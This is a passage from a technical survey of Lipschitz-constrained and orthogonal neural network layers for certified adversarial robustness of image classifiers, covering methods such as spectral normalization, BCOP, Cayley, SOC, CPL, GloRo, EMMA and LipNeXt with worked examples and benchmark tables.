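For example, suppose 20 layers halve a number x and a last layer adds 1. The output is 1 + x/2²⁰, which is easy to invert on paper. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart, so the inverse can recover x only in steps of 1/8. With 24 halvings, the computer rounds the output to exactly 1 for every x between 0 and 1, so no inverse can recover x.

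Behrmann and colleagues traced several practical failures to exploding inverses. Some networks could no longer generate samples, and others computed incorrect gradients when they saved memory by reconstructing earlier activations from later ones. The researchers proposed a training penalty for tasks that need an accurate inverse only near the data, and recommended layers with stable inverses for tasks that need one everywhere.

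A bi-Lipschitz network provides such stability by limiting how much it can shrink a difference as well as how much it can enlarge one. Its constants μ and ν, with 0 < μ ≤ ν, satisfy

μ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ν‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. As *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations* (2024) notes, the inverse then has the corresponding constants 1/ν and 1/μ. For an invertible matrix, the tightest constants are the smallest and largest singular values, so ν/μ is the condition number. For a nonlinear network with g(0) = 0, the earlier derivation still works, and ν/μ bounds the relative change in the output per relative change in the input.

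One way to build such a network is with residual layers x + h(x), where h has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. Adding h(x) changes the distance between two points by at most a fraction c of that distance, so each layer has μ ≥ 1 − c and ν ≤ 1 + c. These bounds multiply across layers. With c = 0.5, ten layers have a lower bound of about 0.001 and an upper bound of about 58, so the bound on ν/μ is about 59,000, even if the network's actual distortion is small.

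*Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) introduces BiLipNet, which combines orthogonal layers with a new type of layer that has proven lower and upper limits on how much it stretches distances. Its bounds are much tighter than those of residual networks that limit each layer's spectral norm. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) uses BiLipNet to plan motion, with ν/μ as an adjustable limit on distortion. Lowering this ratio keeps the planned paths closer to straight lines.

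A complete image classifier can't be bi-Lipschitz, because it reduces thousands of pixel values to a few scores. Any continuous map into fewer dimensions sends some different inputs to the same output, so μ must be zero. A positive lower bound can keep different inputs distinct in the network's internal features, but the final layers must still discard information, and training determines whether they discard the right information.

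## 2019 to 2024: Layers built with a known Lipschitz constant

From 2019, researchers increasingly fixed a network's Lipschitz constant before training instead of measuring it afterwards. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, regardless of its learned weights. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2, which can be computed in a single pass through the network. ReLU and GroupSort already have constant 1, but linear layers are harder to constrain, especially convolutions.

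### Penalties and spectral normalization

Cisse and colleagues took an early step in 2017 with Parseval networks. As Brau and colleagues describe in their tutorial, these add the penalty

(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

to the training loss for each weight matrix W, where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero only if all singular values equal 1. But it competes with the classification loss, so training usually settles on a compromise. Suppose β = 1 and raising a singular value σ lowers the classification loss at a rate of 0.1. The penalty on σ is ½(σ² − 1)², with slope 2σ(σ² − 1), and the two forces balance at σ ≈ 1.024. Twenty such layers can have a combined constant of 1.6, so a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would claim a radius 60% too large.

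For convolutions, Cisse and colleagues applied the penalty to a matrix made by reshaping the filters, which doesn't keep the convolution's Lipschitz constant at or below one. For example, the filter (0.71, 0.71) has a Euclidean norm of about one, but it multiplies a uniform image by about 1.4.

Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalization in 2018 to stabilize generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another classifies images as real or generated. The method divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which is estimated by power iteration. The weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough if it starts from the previous step's vector. If the estimate is accurate, the normalized layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

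### Why every singular value should be one

Spectral normalization divides all of a layer's singular values by the largest one. If they are 5, 1 and 0.5, they become 1, 0.2 and 0.1. The Lipschitz constant is now 1, but the layer shrinks inputs along the other two directions five- and tenfold, and its condition number is still 10.

Small reductions in distance compound with depth. Suppose each of ten layers scales one direction by 0.8. Two images that differ by 1 along this direction differ by only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, after the last layer. A 1-Lipschitz network could have kept the whole difference, so any margin that depends on this direction, and the certified radius with it, is about nine times smaller than it could be.

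Shrinking a direction that doesn't help to separate the classes is harmless, but nobody knows before training which directions those are. The gradient shrinks as well, because backpropagation multiplies it by Wᵀ at each layer, and Wᵀ has the same singular values as W. In the example, only 11% of the gradient along this direction reaches the first layer.

In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) observed this loss of singular values in a convolutional layer trained with spectral normalization. Many of the layer's singular values were close to zero.

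Designers therefore wanted every singular value to equal 1, which makes the layer orthogonal, with a condition number of 1. If no layer shrinks any change in its input, the product bound is tight and doesn't weaken the certificate.

Only a square matrix can preserve lengths in both the forward and backward passes. If a layer has more outputs than inputs, its matrix W can satisfy WᵀW = I, which preserves the length of every input change. If it has fewer outputs than inputs, W can at best satisfy WWᵀ = I, in which case the layer loses some directions of the input but preserves the length of the gradient during backpropagation.

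### Björck iteration and BCOP

A 1971 algorithm by Björck and Bowie finds the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. In its simplest form, it repeats the step

W → W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Brau and colleagues point out that this is exactly gradient descent on the Parseval penalty, with β and the step size both set to ½. Here, though, the classification loss doesn't interfere. Each step changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999, while a value of 0.01 grows only about 1.5 times per step. According to the technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), three steps are often enough during training, while the finished network uses more, such as 15. Stopping early may leave the layer short of orthogonality, but the layer stays 1-Lipschitz if its spectral norm was at most 1 at the start, because the step never takes a value between 0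 and 1 above 1.

This works for an ordinary weight matrix. The full matrix of a convolution is too large, and orthogonalising it directly would destroy the small filter. Li and colleagues instead built orthogonal convolutions from simple pieces, a method they named Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP). Each piece uses a projection P, which keeps part of a pixel's list of channel values and sets the perpendicular part to zero. For a row of pixels v₁, v₂, … that wraps around at the ends, the output at position i is

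P vᵢ + (I − P) vᵢ₋₁.

A horizontal shift leaves one part of each pixel's channel vector in place and moves the perpendicular part one position along the row. The two parts that end up at each position are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add and the total length of the row doesn't change. For a 3 by 3 filter, BCOP combines two horizontal shifts, two vertical shifts and an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels. It constructs all five matrices with Björck iteration.

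This set of convolutions is hard to search with gradient descent because it consists of separate pieces. The pieces are separate because a projection keeps a whole number of dimensions, which can't change gradually. For a one-dimensional filter of width K with n channels, there are 2(K − 1)n + 2 pieces, or 258 for width 3 and 64 channels. Li and colleagues therefore used only projections that keep half the dimensions. They proved that a single connected set with 2n channels can represent every convolution of their type with n channels, though this takes four times as many parameters. BCOP still can't represent every two-dimensional orthogonal convolution.

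On CIFAR-10, their larger network reached a clean accuracy of 72.16% and a certified robust accuracy of 58.26% at the usual radius of 36/255. With spectral normalization, the same architecture reached 67.51% and 53.64%.

### The Cayley transform

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, used a formula that Arthur Cayley published in 1846. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and gives

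Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Any square matrix B of trainable weights gives a suitable A = B − Bᵀ, so ordinary gradient descent can change B freely while Q stays orthogonal.

When A is skew-symmetric, xᵀAx equals its own negative, so it is zero and Ax is perpendicular to x. By Pythagoras, (I + A)x and (I − A)x both have squared length ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖². Q maps the first vector to the second, so it preserves length. This squared length is positive whenever x is nonzero, so I + A always has an inverse.

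For example, take A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. Then

I − A = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] and (I + A)⁻¹ = ½ [[1, −1], [1, 1]],

and their product is Q = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], a rotation by 90 degrees. With entries a and −a in place of 1 and −1, the angle is 2 arctan(a), which approaches 180 degrees as a grows but never reaches it. In general, the transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some direction, which also excludes reflections.

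Trockman and Kolter handled convolutions in frequency space. The Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency, as in the AlexNet bounds of Szegedy and colleagues. The transform preserves length, so the convolution is orthogonal if all these matrices are. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image has 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64, about half of which follow from the others by symmetry. The layer applies the Cayley transform to each matrix, multiplies the Fourier-transformed input by the resulting matrices, and transforms back.

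Other methods, including BCOP, work in kernel space, where they construct a small filter for an ordinary convolution. Constructing the filter slows training, but the trained network can store it and run as fast as an ordinary network. An orthogonal convolution built in frequency space generally has a filter as large as the whole image, so applying it in frequency space takes less computation, even though this requires Fourier transforms for every input, including after training.

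Trockman and Kolter compared several layers in one architecture on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was 59.16% with Cayley layers, 58.29% with BCOP, 57.50% with orthogonalised reshaped filters and 55.71% with spectral normalization. The reshaped filters aren't orthogonal convolutions, yet their certified accuracy was close to that of Cayley layers and their accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly higher, at 66.10% against 65.13%. Training the Cayley network with a Lipschitz limit of 0.85 instead of 1 raised its certified accuracy to 59.99% and lowered its clean accuracy by about one point. Trockman and Kolter suspected from such results that the benefit comes from controlling the Lipschitz constant rather than from orthogonality itself.

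### The matrix exponential

Another way to turn a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one is the exponential series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. For the A in the example above, exp(A) rotates by one radian, or about 57 degrees. Larger entries can give any angle, including 180 degrees, which the Cayley transform cannot produce.

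Singla and Feizi (2021) applied the series to filters in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*. With one channel, flipping a filter transposes its full matrix, so subtracting the flipped filter from the original makes the matrix skew-symmetric. For example, (0, 0, 0.5) minus its flip is (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which takes half the difference between a pixel's two neighbours. With several channels, the flip also exchanges input and output channels. Their layer, SOC, applies the convolution repeatedly to compute the powers of A and adds up the results.

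The sum has to stop somewhere. Singla and Feizi proved that after k terms the error in spectral norm is at most

‖A‖ᵏ / k!.

With ‖A‖ ≤ 1.8 and 12 terms, this is about 0.0000024. The layer's Lipschitz constant could exceed 1 by that amount, and the excess adds up to about 0.00005 over 20 layers. BCOP has no comparable guarantee for its numerical errors.

In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, SOC's certified accuracy was 3.91 percentage points higher than BCOP's, and training took 54.6% less time. With 30 or more layers, SOC's clean and certified accuracy were both at least ten points higher.

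The drawback is that each layer performs several convolutions for every input. *Orthogonium* (2026), which presents a software library for such layers, notes that one can compute the series once and store the result as a single larger filter. But twelve terms of a 3 by 3 filter give a 23 by 23 filter, and standard software is optimised for small filters, so the speedup is limited.

### Rescaled and residual layers

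Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, gave up exact orthogonality for a simple rescaling. Their layer, AOL, starts from any matrix P. Let mᵢⱼ be the entries of PᵀP and let rᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in its row i. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b²,

‖Px‖² = Σ mᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ ≤ Σ |mᵢⱼ| (xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2 = Σ rᵢ xᵢ².

Dividing column i of P by √rᵢ cancels the factor rᵢ, so the rescaled matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. For example, P = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] has singular values 1.62 and 0.62, with r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 3. After rescaling, the singular values are 1 and 0.41. If the columns of P are perpendicular, rᵢ is the squared length of column i, and the rescaled matrix is exactly orthogonal. The calculation needs no iteration, and for convolutions it works directly on the filter.

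Spectral normalization satisfies the same inequality when every rᵢ equals σ₁². Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, used an algebraic condition of this kind to derive several existing layers and a new one.

Some designs build the activation into the layer. The Convex Potential Layer (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), is

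x → x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

CPL is the residual layer that Murari and colleagues later studied, with the largest correction that keeps it 1-Lipschitz. If all units are active, it multiplies a direction with singular value σ by 1 − 2σ²/‖W‖². It therefore preserves the direction when σ is zero (factor 1), erases it when σ is about 0.71 times the largest singular value (factor 0), and reverses it when σ is the largest singular value (factor −1).

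Using the single number ‖W‖² for every unit also makes some units nearly useless. With W = diag(1, 0.1) and b = 0, CPL turns x₁ into −|x₁| but reduces a positive x₂ by only 2%. SLL, the new layer of Araujo and colleagues, replaces ‖W‖² with a separate number for each unit, calculated as in AOL from the rows of WWᵀ. In its simplest form, SLL turns the same input into (−|x₁|, −|x₂|), so both units have their full effect.

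*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL, CPL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal when trained for certification, even though none of these methods forces them to be. This suggests that training itself tends to produce singular values close to 1.

### Comparing the layers under equal training time

Studies of new layers used different architectures and training times, so their results were hard to compare. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) tested seven layers in the same convolutional architecture with the same loss and optimiser. Six are described above. The seventh, LOT, sets all singular values of V to 1 by computing V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) in frequency space with ten steps of Newton's method.

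They trained each network for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one graphics processor instead of for a fixed number of passes through the data, so networks with slower layers completed fewer passes. They used four network sizes, from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters, and chose the learning rate and weight decay for each setting from 16 trial runs. The next table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 for each layer at its best network size. The second column counts passes through the CIFAR data in two hours for a network with about 25 million parameters. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small images, and Imagenette has ten easily distinguished classes of larger images.

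| Layer | Passes in 2 h | CIFAR-10, 2 h | CIFAR-10, 24 h | CIFAR-100, 24 h | Tiny ImageNet, 24 h | Imagenette, 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 367 | 57.9% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 94 | 57.9% | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 70 | 58.1% | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |
| CPL | 522 | 61.6% | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 11 | 59.6% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
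| SLL | 353 | 59.8% | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| SOC | 201 | 60.3% | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |

On both CIFAR datasets, CPL was best after two hours and SOC was best after 10 and 24 hours. Under every time budget, LOT led on Tiny ImageNet and CPL led on Imagenette, though LOT was only 0.1 points ahead of AOL after two hours. The study reports one figure per setting without a margin of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The Imagenette figures are high partly because the radius is tiny for images of that size, allowing an attacker to change only 1,296 of the 196,608 entries by one brightness level.

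CPL trained almost as fast as an ordinary convolution and SOC about three times more slowly. BCOP, Cayley and LOT took much longer. The frequency-space layers also used the most memory, because they store a matrix for every frequency, and the largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 gigabytes. After training, AOL and BCOP take no more computation than an ordinary convolution, while CPL and SLL require two convolutions and SOC several. Prach and colleagues therefore recommended CPL for most purposes, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when the finished network must be fast. But CPL was sensitive to its starting weights, and one of its CIFAR-100 networks failed to train because of numerical errors.

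The results don't favour exact orthogonality. CPL beat the orthogonal BCOP and Cayley layers on every dataset after 24 hours of training, and Prach and colleagues found no sign that AOL, CPL or SLL suffered from vanishing gradients. Performance seemed to depend most on how easily a layer can leave its input unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can do this by making their correction small. AOL and LOT start training close to the identity, while BCOP and Cayley do neither.

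Prach and colleagues suggested that the activation explains this pattern. Orthogonal matrices prevent the linear layers from shrinking differences between inputs, but MaxMin, the activation in their networks, can still shrink them. MaxMin sorts pairs of entries, so it maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), although they are 1.41 apart. Sorting a pair a second time changes nothing, so if the next layer is the identity, the following MaxMin merges no more inputs. If the next layer rotates the pair, the following MaxMin can merge more.

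Prach and colleagues left the Sandwich layer, a 1-Lipschitz design that places the activation between two matrices, out of their main comparison. Its gradients did shrink in tests, with the norm falling from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first. They also excluded ECO, because its published code produced layers with constants above 1 in their architecture. Spectral normalization wasn't among the seven layers compared either, but it had trailed BCOP by 4.6 points in tests by Li and colleagues and Cayley by 3.5 points in tests by Trockman and Kolter. Keeping singular values from collapsing therefore appears to help certification, but making all of them exactly 1 did not distinguish the best layers from the rest.

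## 2021 to 2026: Training for large margins and scaling to ImageNet

A network built from 1-Lipschitz layers gives a valid certificate for every prediction, but the certified radius is only the margin divided by √2. Brau and colleagues point out that if training ignores the margin, the certified radii can be correct but close to zero. From 2021, researchers developed losses that produce larger margins and used them to train networks big enough for ImageNet.

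### Losses with a target margin

Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't include a target radius. How much an image influences training depends on its margin M, which is negative if the prediction is wrong, and on the temperature T, which Béthune and colleagues studied. With T = 100 and M = 0.05, the two-class loss is only 0.007, so increasing the margin further barely reduces the loss, even though the certified radius is only 0.035, a quarter of the usual 36/255. With T = 1, images whose margins are already large enough still strongly influence training.

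The hinge loss includes the target explicitly:

max(0, √2 L ε − M).

With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the target margin is 0.2. An image with a margin of 0.05 has a loss of 0.15, and any image with a margin above 0.2 has a loss of zero. Training images may therefore end up with margins just above 0.2, and new images with slightly smaller margins would miss the target.

Lipschitz-margin training, described earlier, combines the target with cross-entropy by adding it to the scores of the wrong classes. Prach and Lampert added an adjustable temperature when they introduced AOL layers. For two classes, their loss is

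t × log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)),

where m is the offset, typically √2 L ε. Here t divides the scores, so it corresponds to 1/T. As t approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss. A larger t continues to reward margins beyond the target. With m = 0.2 and M = 0.3, raising the margin further lowers the loss at a rate of 0.12 if t = 0.05 and 0.40 if t = 0.25. Brau and colleagues note that larger values of t improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

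This trade-off may explain some differences in results that seem to come from the layers. In the comparison Hu and colleagues published with LipNeXt, large AOL and CPL networks have almost the same certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 (64.0% and 64.4%). At 108/255, AOL has higher certified accuracy than CPL (49.0% compared with 33.0%), but its clean accuracy is lower (71.6% compared with 78.5%).

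### GloRo networks and the abstain class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the network's output. Their GloRo networks have one more class than the data, which means "abstain". If j is the class with the highest ordinary score, the abstain score is

max over i ≠ j of (f_i(x) + ε K_ij),

where K_ij is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f_j − f_i. This is the score that the most threatening rival could reach, relative to class j, after a change of size ε. If f_j is higher, no rival can overtake it and the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network abstains.

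During training, "abstain" is never the correct label, so ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes penalises every image that the network can't certify. For example, suppose an image of class 1 has the scores 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, and K_ij is 3 for every pair. With ε = 36/255, the abstain score is

0.7 + 0.141 × 3 = 1.124,

which is above 1.0, so the network abstains. The exponentials of the four scores are 2.718, 2.014, 1.221 and 3.076, with a sum of 9.029. The loss is −log(2.718/9.029), or 1.20. Without the abstain class it would be 0.78.

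The extra class also changes the gradient. The abstain score includes the score of class 2, so the loss now falls by 0.56 per unit decrease in that score, compared with 0.34 without the extra class. The loss also falls by 0.048 per unit decrease in K, so training flattens the network as well as separating the scores. If K falls to 2 while the scores stay the same, the abstain score becomes 0.98 and the image is certified. The largest certifiable radius grows from 0.3/3 = 0.10 to 0.3/2 = 0.15. The loss is still 1.15, so training continues to increase the margin.

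Leino and colleagues computed K from the layers' spectral norms and the last layer's weight vectors. They estimated the spectral norms with a few rounds of power iteration per training step, and ran it to convergence after each pass through the data and for the final certificates. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained with a variant of the loss that weighs correct predictions and certified predictions separately, reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Lipschitz-margin training had reached 63.1% and 38.1%, although the networks and training settings differed. The GloRo network checked all 10,000 test images in 0.4 seconds. Randomized smoothing reached a higher certified accuracy, 64.2%, but took over ten hours and gave only a probabilistic guarantee.

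### Why a global bound can be enough

Hein and Andriushchenko had expected global Lipschitz constants to be too coarse for deep networks. Leino and colleagues proved that, in principle, using the global constant need not lower the best achievable certified accuracy. For any two-class network and any finite set of images that its local constants certify at radius ε, they showed that another function gives all these images the same labels and certifies them at the same radius using its own global constant.

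In the proof, any two of these images with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and would have to receive both labels. Every point in the input space is then given the label of the nearest image in the set, and d(x) is defined as the distance from x to the boundary between the two labels. A point on this boundary is equally far from its nearest image of each label. Since those two images are more than 2ε apart, the point is more than ε from both, and therefore from every image in the set.

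Define g(x) as d(x)/ε on one side of the boundary and −d(x)/ε on the other. The signed distance changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so g has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε. Within distance ε of any image, g can therefore change by at most ε × (1/ε) = 1. Since |g| is greater than 1 at every image in the set, the global constant certifies each one. A similar construction works for more than two classes.

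The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a function. The function is constructed from the same images it has to certify, so there is no guarantee for new ones, and the size of the network is not limited. The theorem also assumes that the global constant is known exactly. For the CIFAR-10 network, the upper bound was 15.8, while the steepest slope Leino and colleagues found was 11.0. They estimated that using 11.0 instead would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. The steepest slopes found near individual test images averaged 3.7, so the trained network was far from the theorem's ideal function, whose slope is the same almost everywhere.

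### EMMA and LiResNet

The abstain score depends only on the closest rival class, which can change during training. Hu, Zou and colleagues found in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) that it changed more often when there were more classes. During the first 100 passes through the data, the closest rival changed from one pass to the next for over 30% of the images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, compared with about 10% in CIFAR-10. Training could therefore lose progress against one rival while concentrating on another.

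Their loss, EMMA, raises the scores of all the wrong classes at once. For an image of class y, it replaces each f_i with

f_i + r_i K_yi, where r_i = (f_y − f_i)/K_yi, limited to the range from 0 to ε.

The value r_i is the radius already certified against class i, and the gradient calculation treats it as a constant. If class i scores higher than class y, then r_i = 0 and training improves accuracy first. If the certified radius is between 0 and ε, the adjustment raises class i's score to equal class y's. Once the radius exceeds ε, the adjustment stops growing.

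In the GloRo example with K = 3, r₂ is 0.1 and r₃ is limited to 0.141. The adjusted scores are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.62, and the loss is 0.99. Lowering the score of class 3 reduces the loss at a rate of 0.26, almost twice the rate under the GloRo loss. In tests with the same network, EMMA raised certified accuracy over the GloRo loss by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and more than one point on Tiny ImageNet.

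Hu and colleagues also changed the architecture. An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), and the usual bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus that of g. This bound is often loose. For example, if g rotates its input by 90 degrees, the bound is 2, but x and g(x) are perpendicular, so their sum is only √2 times as long as x. For twelve such blocks in sequence, the bound is 4,096, although the true constant is 64.

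LiResNet uses blocks of the form x + Conv(x), where Conv is a single convolution, and applies the activation after the sum. Each block is therefore one linear map, whose norm power iteration can estimate directly. The residual form made deep networks easier to train, although an ordinary convolution could represent the same map. On CIFAR-10, LiResNet's certified accuracy rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.6% with 18. An ordinary convolutional network fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and failed to train with 18. A conventional residual network stayed near 60%. LiResNet stopped improving at about 30 blocks, where it reached 66.9%.

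LiResNet, which has 86 million parameters, gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Checking all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. A radius of 36/255 is a very mild test for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, because an attacker who changes every color value equally can shift each by only 0.09 of a brightness level. A radius of 1, which is common in work on randomized smoothing, allows 0.66 of a level.

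Having many classes was another difficulty. Going from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained LiResNet by only 10%, but it lowered both the clean and certified accuracy of networks trained to certify a radius of 1 by 30%.

### More capacity and exact reflections

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023; conference version 2024), Hu, Leino and colleagues argued that Lipschitz networks underfit because they lack capacity. They started from a LiResNet with 70.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raised this to 73.4% by adding eight wide fully connected layers near the output. Making the fully connected layers orthogonal raised it to 74.5%, and giving the eight new layers a residual form raised it to 75.6%. Better use of generated images then raised it to 78.1%.

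They made these layers orthogonal with the Cholesky decomposition, which finds a triangular matrix C such that CCᵀ = VVᵀ for any invertible matrix V. The matrix W = C⁻¹V is then orthogonal, because

WWᵀ = C⁻¹VVᵀ(C⁻¹)ᵀ = C⁻¹CCᵀ(C⁻¹)ᵀ = I.

Cholesky orthogonalization is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform. In otherwise identical networks, Cholesky and matrix exponential layers both reached 78.1%, Cayley layers 77.2%, and ordinary layers with a norm penalty 77.0%. The choice of orthogonal layer therefore mattered less than the added capacity or the data.

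Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced a layer that needs no iteration. From a matrix V with fewer columns than rows, their BRO layer computes

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

P is the projection onto the directions spanned by the columns of V, so W reverses those directions and leaves the perpendicular ones unchanged. W is orthogonal because it is symmetric and P² = P, which gives W² = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I. A single BRO matrix is always symmetric, so it can't represent orthogonal matrices that aren't, such as a rotation by 90 degrees. For convolutions, the layer applies the formula separately at each frequency.

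Lai and colleagues found that the Newton iteration in LOT layers could lose orthogonality when the weights were ill-conditioned, even in 64-bit arithmetic. The condition number matters here because it affects the accuracy of a matrix computation, which is why von Neumann and Goldstine studied it.

They also examined a loss that adds

−γ × max(M, 0)

to cross-entropy, to reward larger margins directly. The slope of this term jumps from 0 to −γ when an image becomes correctly classified. It then stays at −γ however large the margin grows, so it can dominate the gradient once the cross-entropy term has flattened out. Lai and colleagues proved that a low-capacity model, measured by how well it can match random labels, has a higher minimum loss when the loss demands a margin. It can't give every image a large one. Their logit-annealing loss therefore reduces the push on images whose margins are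 already comfortably above the target, which leaves more capacity for the others.

### LipNeXt

The orthogonal layers described so far store unconstrained weights and convert them into an orthogonal matrix during training, which adds computation to every pass. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented in January 2026, stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and updates it without leaving the set of orthogonal matrices. This set is a manifold, a curved surface in the space of all matrices. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X and η is the step size, the basic update is

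A = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX), X → X exp(−ηA).

A is skew-symmetric, so its exponential and the new X are both orthogonal. For example, let X be the 2 by 2 identity, let G have a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let η = 0.01. An ordinary gradient step gives [[1, −0.01], [0, 1]], whose spectral norm is about 1.005. The manifold step rotates X by 0.005 radians and keeps both singular values at 1. In practice, the Adam optimiser smooths and rescales the gradients before each step.

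An exact matrix exponential takes too much computation for large matrices. But each exponent covers only one small training step, so a few terms of the series are enough. If its Frobenius norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2,

where A now stands for the whole exponent. It adds the cubic term for norms up to 0.25 and the quartic term for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential only beyond that. SOC needed about twelve terms because its exponential has to produce the entire weight matrix.

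The truncated series doesn't give an exactly orthogonal matrix. For a rotation by a small angle a, the three terms above stretch vectors by a factor of about 1 + a⁴/8. In two dimensions, a Frobenius norm of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 0.035, so the error is about 0.0000002 per step. After 1,000 such steps, the singular values would be about 1.0002. LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ at the end of each pass through the data and replaces X with UVᵀ, which sets every singular value back to 1. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.3% instead of 73.2%.

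LipNeXt also avoids constructing convolution filters. It mixes the channels at each pixel with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some channels by one pixel, and applies Rᵀ to undo the mixing. By default, one sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions and the rest stay in place. The shifts wrap around at the edges, so they only rearrange entries and preserve length. If v(i, j) is the list of channel values at a pixel, the result is

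P₀v(i, j) + P₁v(i − 1, j) + P₂v(i + 1, j) + P₃v(i, j − 1) + P₄v(i, j + 1),

where the P's are projections onto perpendicular sets of directions that together cover all the channels. This is closely related to the pieces from which BCOP builds its filters. Mathematically it is still an orthogonal convolution, but of a restricted kind that requires only matrix multiplications and shifts.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a filter acting on a single channel preserves length only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem holds for filters that are small compared with the image, but not in general. For example, on a row of four pixels that wraps around, the filter (−1, 1, 1, 1)/2 also preserves length. The exception doesn't affect LipNeXt's certificates, because shifts preserve length in any case. The proportion of shifted channels did affect certified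 accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 53.6% with no shifts, 67.4% with every channel shifted, and 73.2% with the default proportion.

After the shift, each block applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The ImageNet networks have 32 blocks. With 4,096 channels, the two matrices in each block together have about 34 million entries, so the network has about one billion parameters. With 5,792 channels, it has about two billion.

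At a radius of 1, the larger network reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for this radius and for 36/255. Going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. In tests with 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 blocks.

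### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the stated L2 radius, in percent. "Recipe" is the modified LiResNet with extra fully connected layers. Lai and colleagues built BRONet from BRO layers. Its figures, and those for the recipe without generated images, come from the LipNeXt comparison.

| Year | Network | Generated images | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | ImageNet clean | ImageNet, 36/255 |
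|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GloRo | no | 77.0 | 58.4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | SOC | no | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 | 47.8 | 34.8 | – | – |
| 2022 | AOL | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 43.7 | 33.7 | – | – |
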